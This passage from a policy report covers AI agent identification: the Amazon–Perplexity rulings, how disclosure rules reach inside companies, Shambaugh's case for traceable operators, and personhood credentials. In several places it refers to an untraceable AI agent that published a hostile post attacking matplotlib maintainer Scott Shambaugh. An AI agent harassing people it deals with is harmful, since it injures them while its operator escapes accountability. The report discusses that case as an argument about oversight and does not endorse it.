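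Civil-liberties groups supported the result. EFF, a digital rights group, called it legally and technically right. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the two laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On September 10, the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

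Amazon then turned to contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also just begun blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta said in its launch announcement that Muse can't see people's passwords. Amazon has evidently found a way to recognize Muse without relying on it to identify itself.

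The August ruling suggests that hacking law would be of little help to an employer either. If the user is the one who accesses a computer, then Alice accesses the finance service when her browser agent files a claim, and she is allowed to use that service. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who misuse information they are entitled to obtain don't violate the federal hacking law. An employer has a stronger case with a written policy that requires employees to disclose their agents.

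### Which rules reach inside a company

| Rule | Who has the duty | Agents inside an employer's systems | Dealings with the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1) | The agent's provider | Only when the agent interacts with a person who may not realize it | Yes, unless the AI is obvious |
| Article 50(2) | The provider of the AI system | Some generated text; no browser actions or source code | Yes, with the same exclusions |
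| California's bot law | Whoever uses the bot | No | Deception about sales or votes |
| Utah and Maine laws | The business | No | Consumer transactions |
| A website's terms | Whoever accepted them | Only on systems whose supplier sets such terms | Yes |
| The employer's own policy | Its employees | Yes | Yes, for employees' agents |

The employer's policy is the only rule here that can require a disclosure mark on every commit, ticket and payment, and it's also the easiest to change. But it doesn't bind outside contributors or intruders, and a duty to disclose is only as effective as the company's means of checking compliance.

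### Should every agent be traceable to a person?

Scott Shambaugh, the target of the matplotlib agent's hostile post, argues for strict identification in a follow-up that the AI Incident Database reproduces. The news site Ars Technica covered the attack, then admitted publishing AI-generated quotations and attributing them to him. The reporter apologized and took responsibility. Shambaugh considers this an example of accountability working, because readers knew whom to blame and the publication had a reputation to protect.

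The agent had no such reputation, and nobody could trace it to its operator. Shambaugh therefore wants rules that require AI agents to be identified, make operators liable and make agents' owners traceable, with platforms obliged to enforce them. The argument is much the same whether or not the operator ordered the post, because an operator nobody can trace can use an agent to harass people without consequences and is under no outside pressure to supervise it.

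Traceability would also let a maintainer contact the owner of a malfunctioning agent instead of arguing with the agent, a platform stop all of one operator's agents at once, and a court identify whom to summon.

The main practical objection, as with a company's registry, is that the worst operators won't sign up. Shambaugh concedes that safeguards at the major AI companies won't help with open-source models running on personal computers. Platforms could refuse unregistered agents, but they would first have to recognize those agents or demand identification from everyone, including people who don't use agents.

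When agents identify themselves, websites also gain power over their users. Amazon, which launched its own agent products in 2025, could have blocked Comet if the agent had identified itself in its user-agent string. A shop could use the same signal to block a security risk or a competitor that finds customers lower prices.

Tying every agent request to a named person could greatly reduce privacy. Zhang and colleagues had to analyze encrypted traffic to infer which agents a person used, and they were often wrong. If each request carried an identifier for that person, websites could find this out by comparing their records. Someone who used an agent to research an illness or contact a journalist would leave a record tied to their name.

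One compromise is to require an agent to tell everyone it interacts with that it is an agent, while a registrar keeps a private record of its owner and reveals it only after serious abuse or a court order. Vehicle license plates work in roughly this way. The registrar's records would be a tempting target for thieves and governments, so this would reduce the privacy problem but not remove it.

Under the Commission's guidelines, agents should also disclose on whose behalf they act. This makes sense when an agent negotiates a contract, since the other side needs to know who will be bound by it, but less so when an agent asks a question in a public forum where people may post anonymously. The objection mostly doesn't apply inside a company, where the employer already knows who its employees are and has good reason to know which agent prepared a payment in an employee's name.

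### Personhood credentials

Another approach is to verify people instead of detecting agents. A personhood credential digitally proves that its holder is human without revealing who they are. In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues set two requirements. An issuer must give each person at most one credential, and the issuer and the websites that accept it must not be able to trace what the holder does, even by working together.

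A typical design works like this:

1. An issuer checks that Alice is a person who doesn't already have a credential, for example by examining her passport.
2. Her phone generates a secret key, and the issuer signs a credential for it without seeing the key.
3. When a website asks for proof, her phone shows through a zero-knowledge proof that she holds a valid credential. This is a cryptographic method that proves a statement without revealing anything else, so the website doesn't learn which credential she has.
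4. The phone also computes a pseudonym from her secret key and the website's name:

```text
pseudonym = F(secret key, website name)
```

The function F always gives the same result for the same inputs, so Alice has one pseudonym at each website and can't open a thousand accounts there. The results for different websites look unrelated, so two websites can't match their records by pseudonym.

Requiring a credential to open an account could have helped GitHub deal with the matplotlib agent. GitHub could have blocked the operator's pseudonym, which would have kept the operator from returning with a new account. Shambaugh would still not have learned the operator's name, but the attack would have had lasting consequences for the operator. However, people without documents may be unable to get a credential, and a few issuers could decide who may take part in online life.

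A personhood credential doesn't prove that its holder performed an action. The holder can unlock it and let an agent continue, lend it to someone else or lose it to a thief. The website would receive a valid proof in each case. Limiting each person to one credential stops an operator from posing as thousands of people, but an agent can still pose as the person whose credential it uses.

The credential would therefore add little at Alice's company, which checked that she was human when it hired her. The finance service needs evidence that she approved payment 1311 herself, such as a hardware-key signature over the payment's details.
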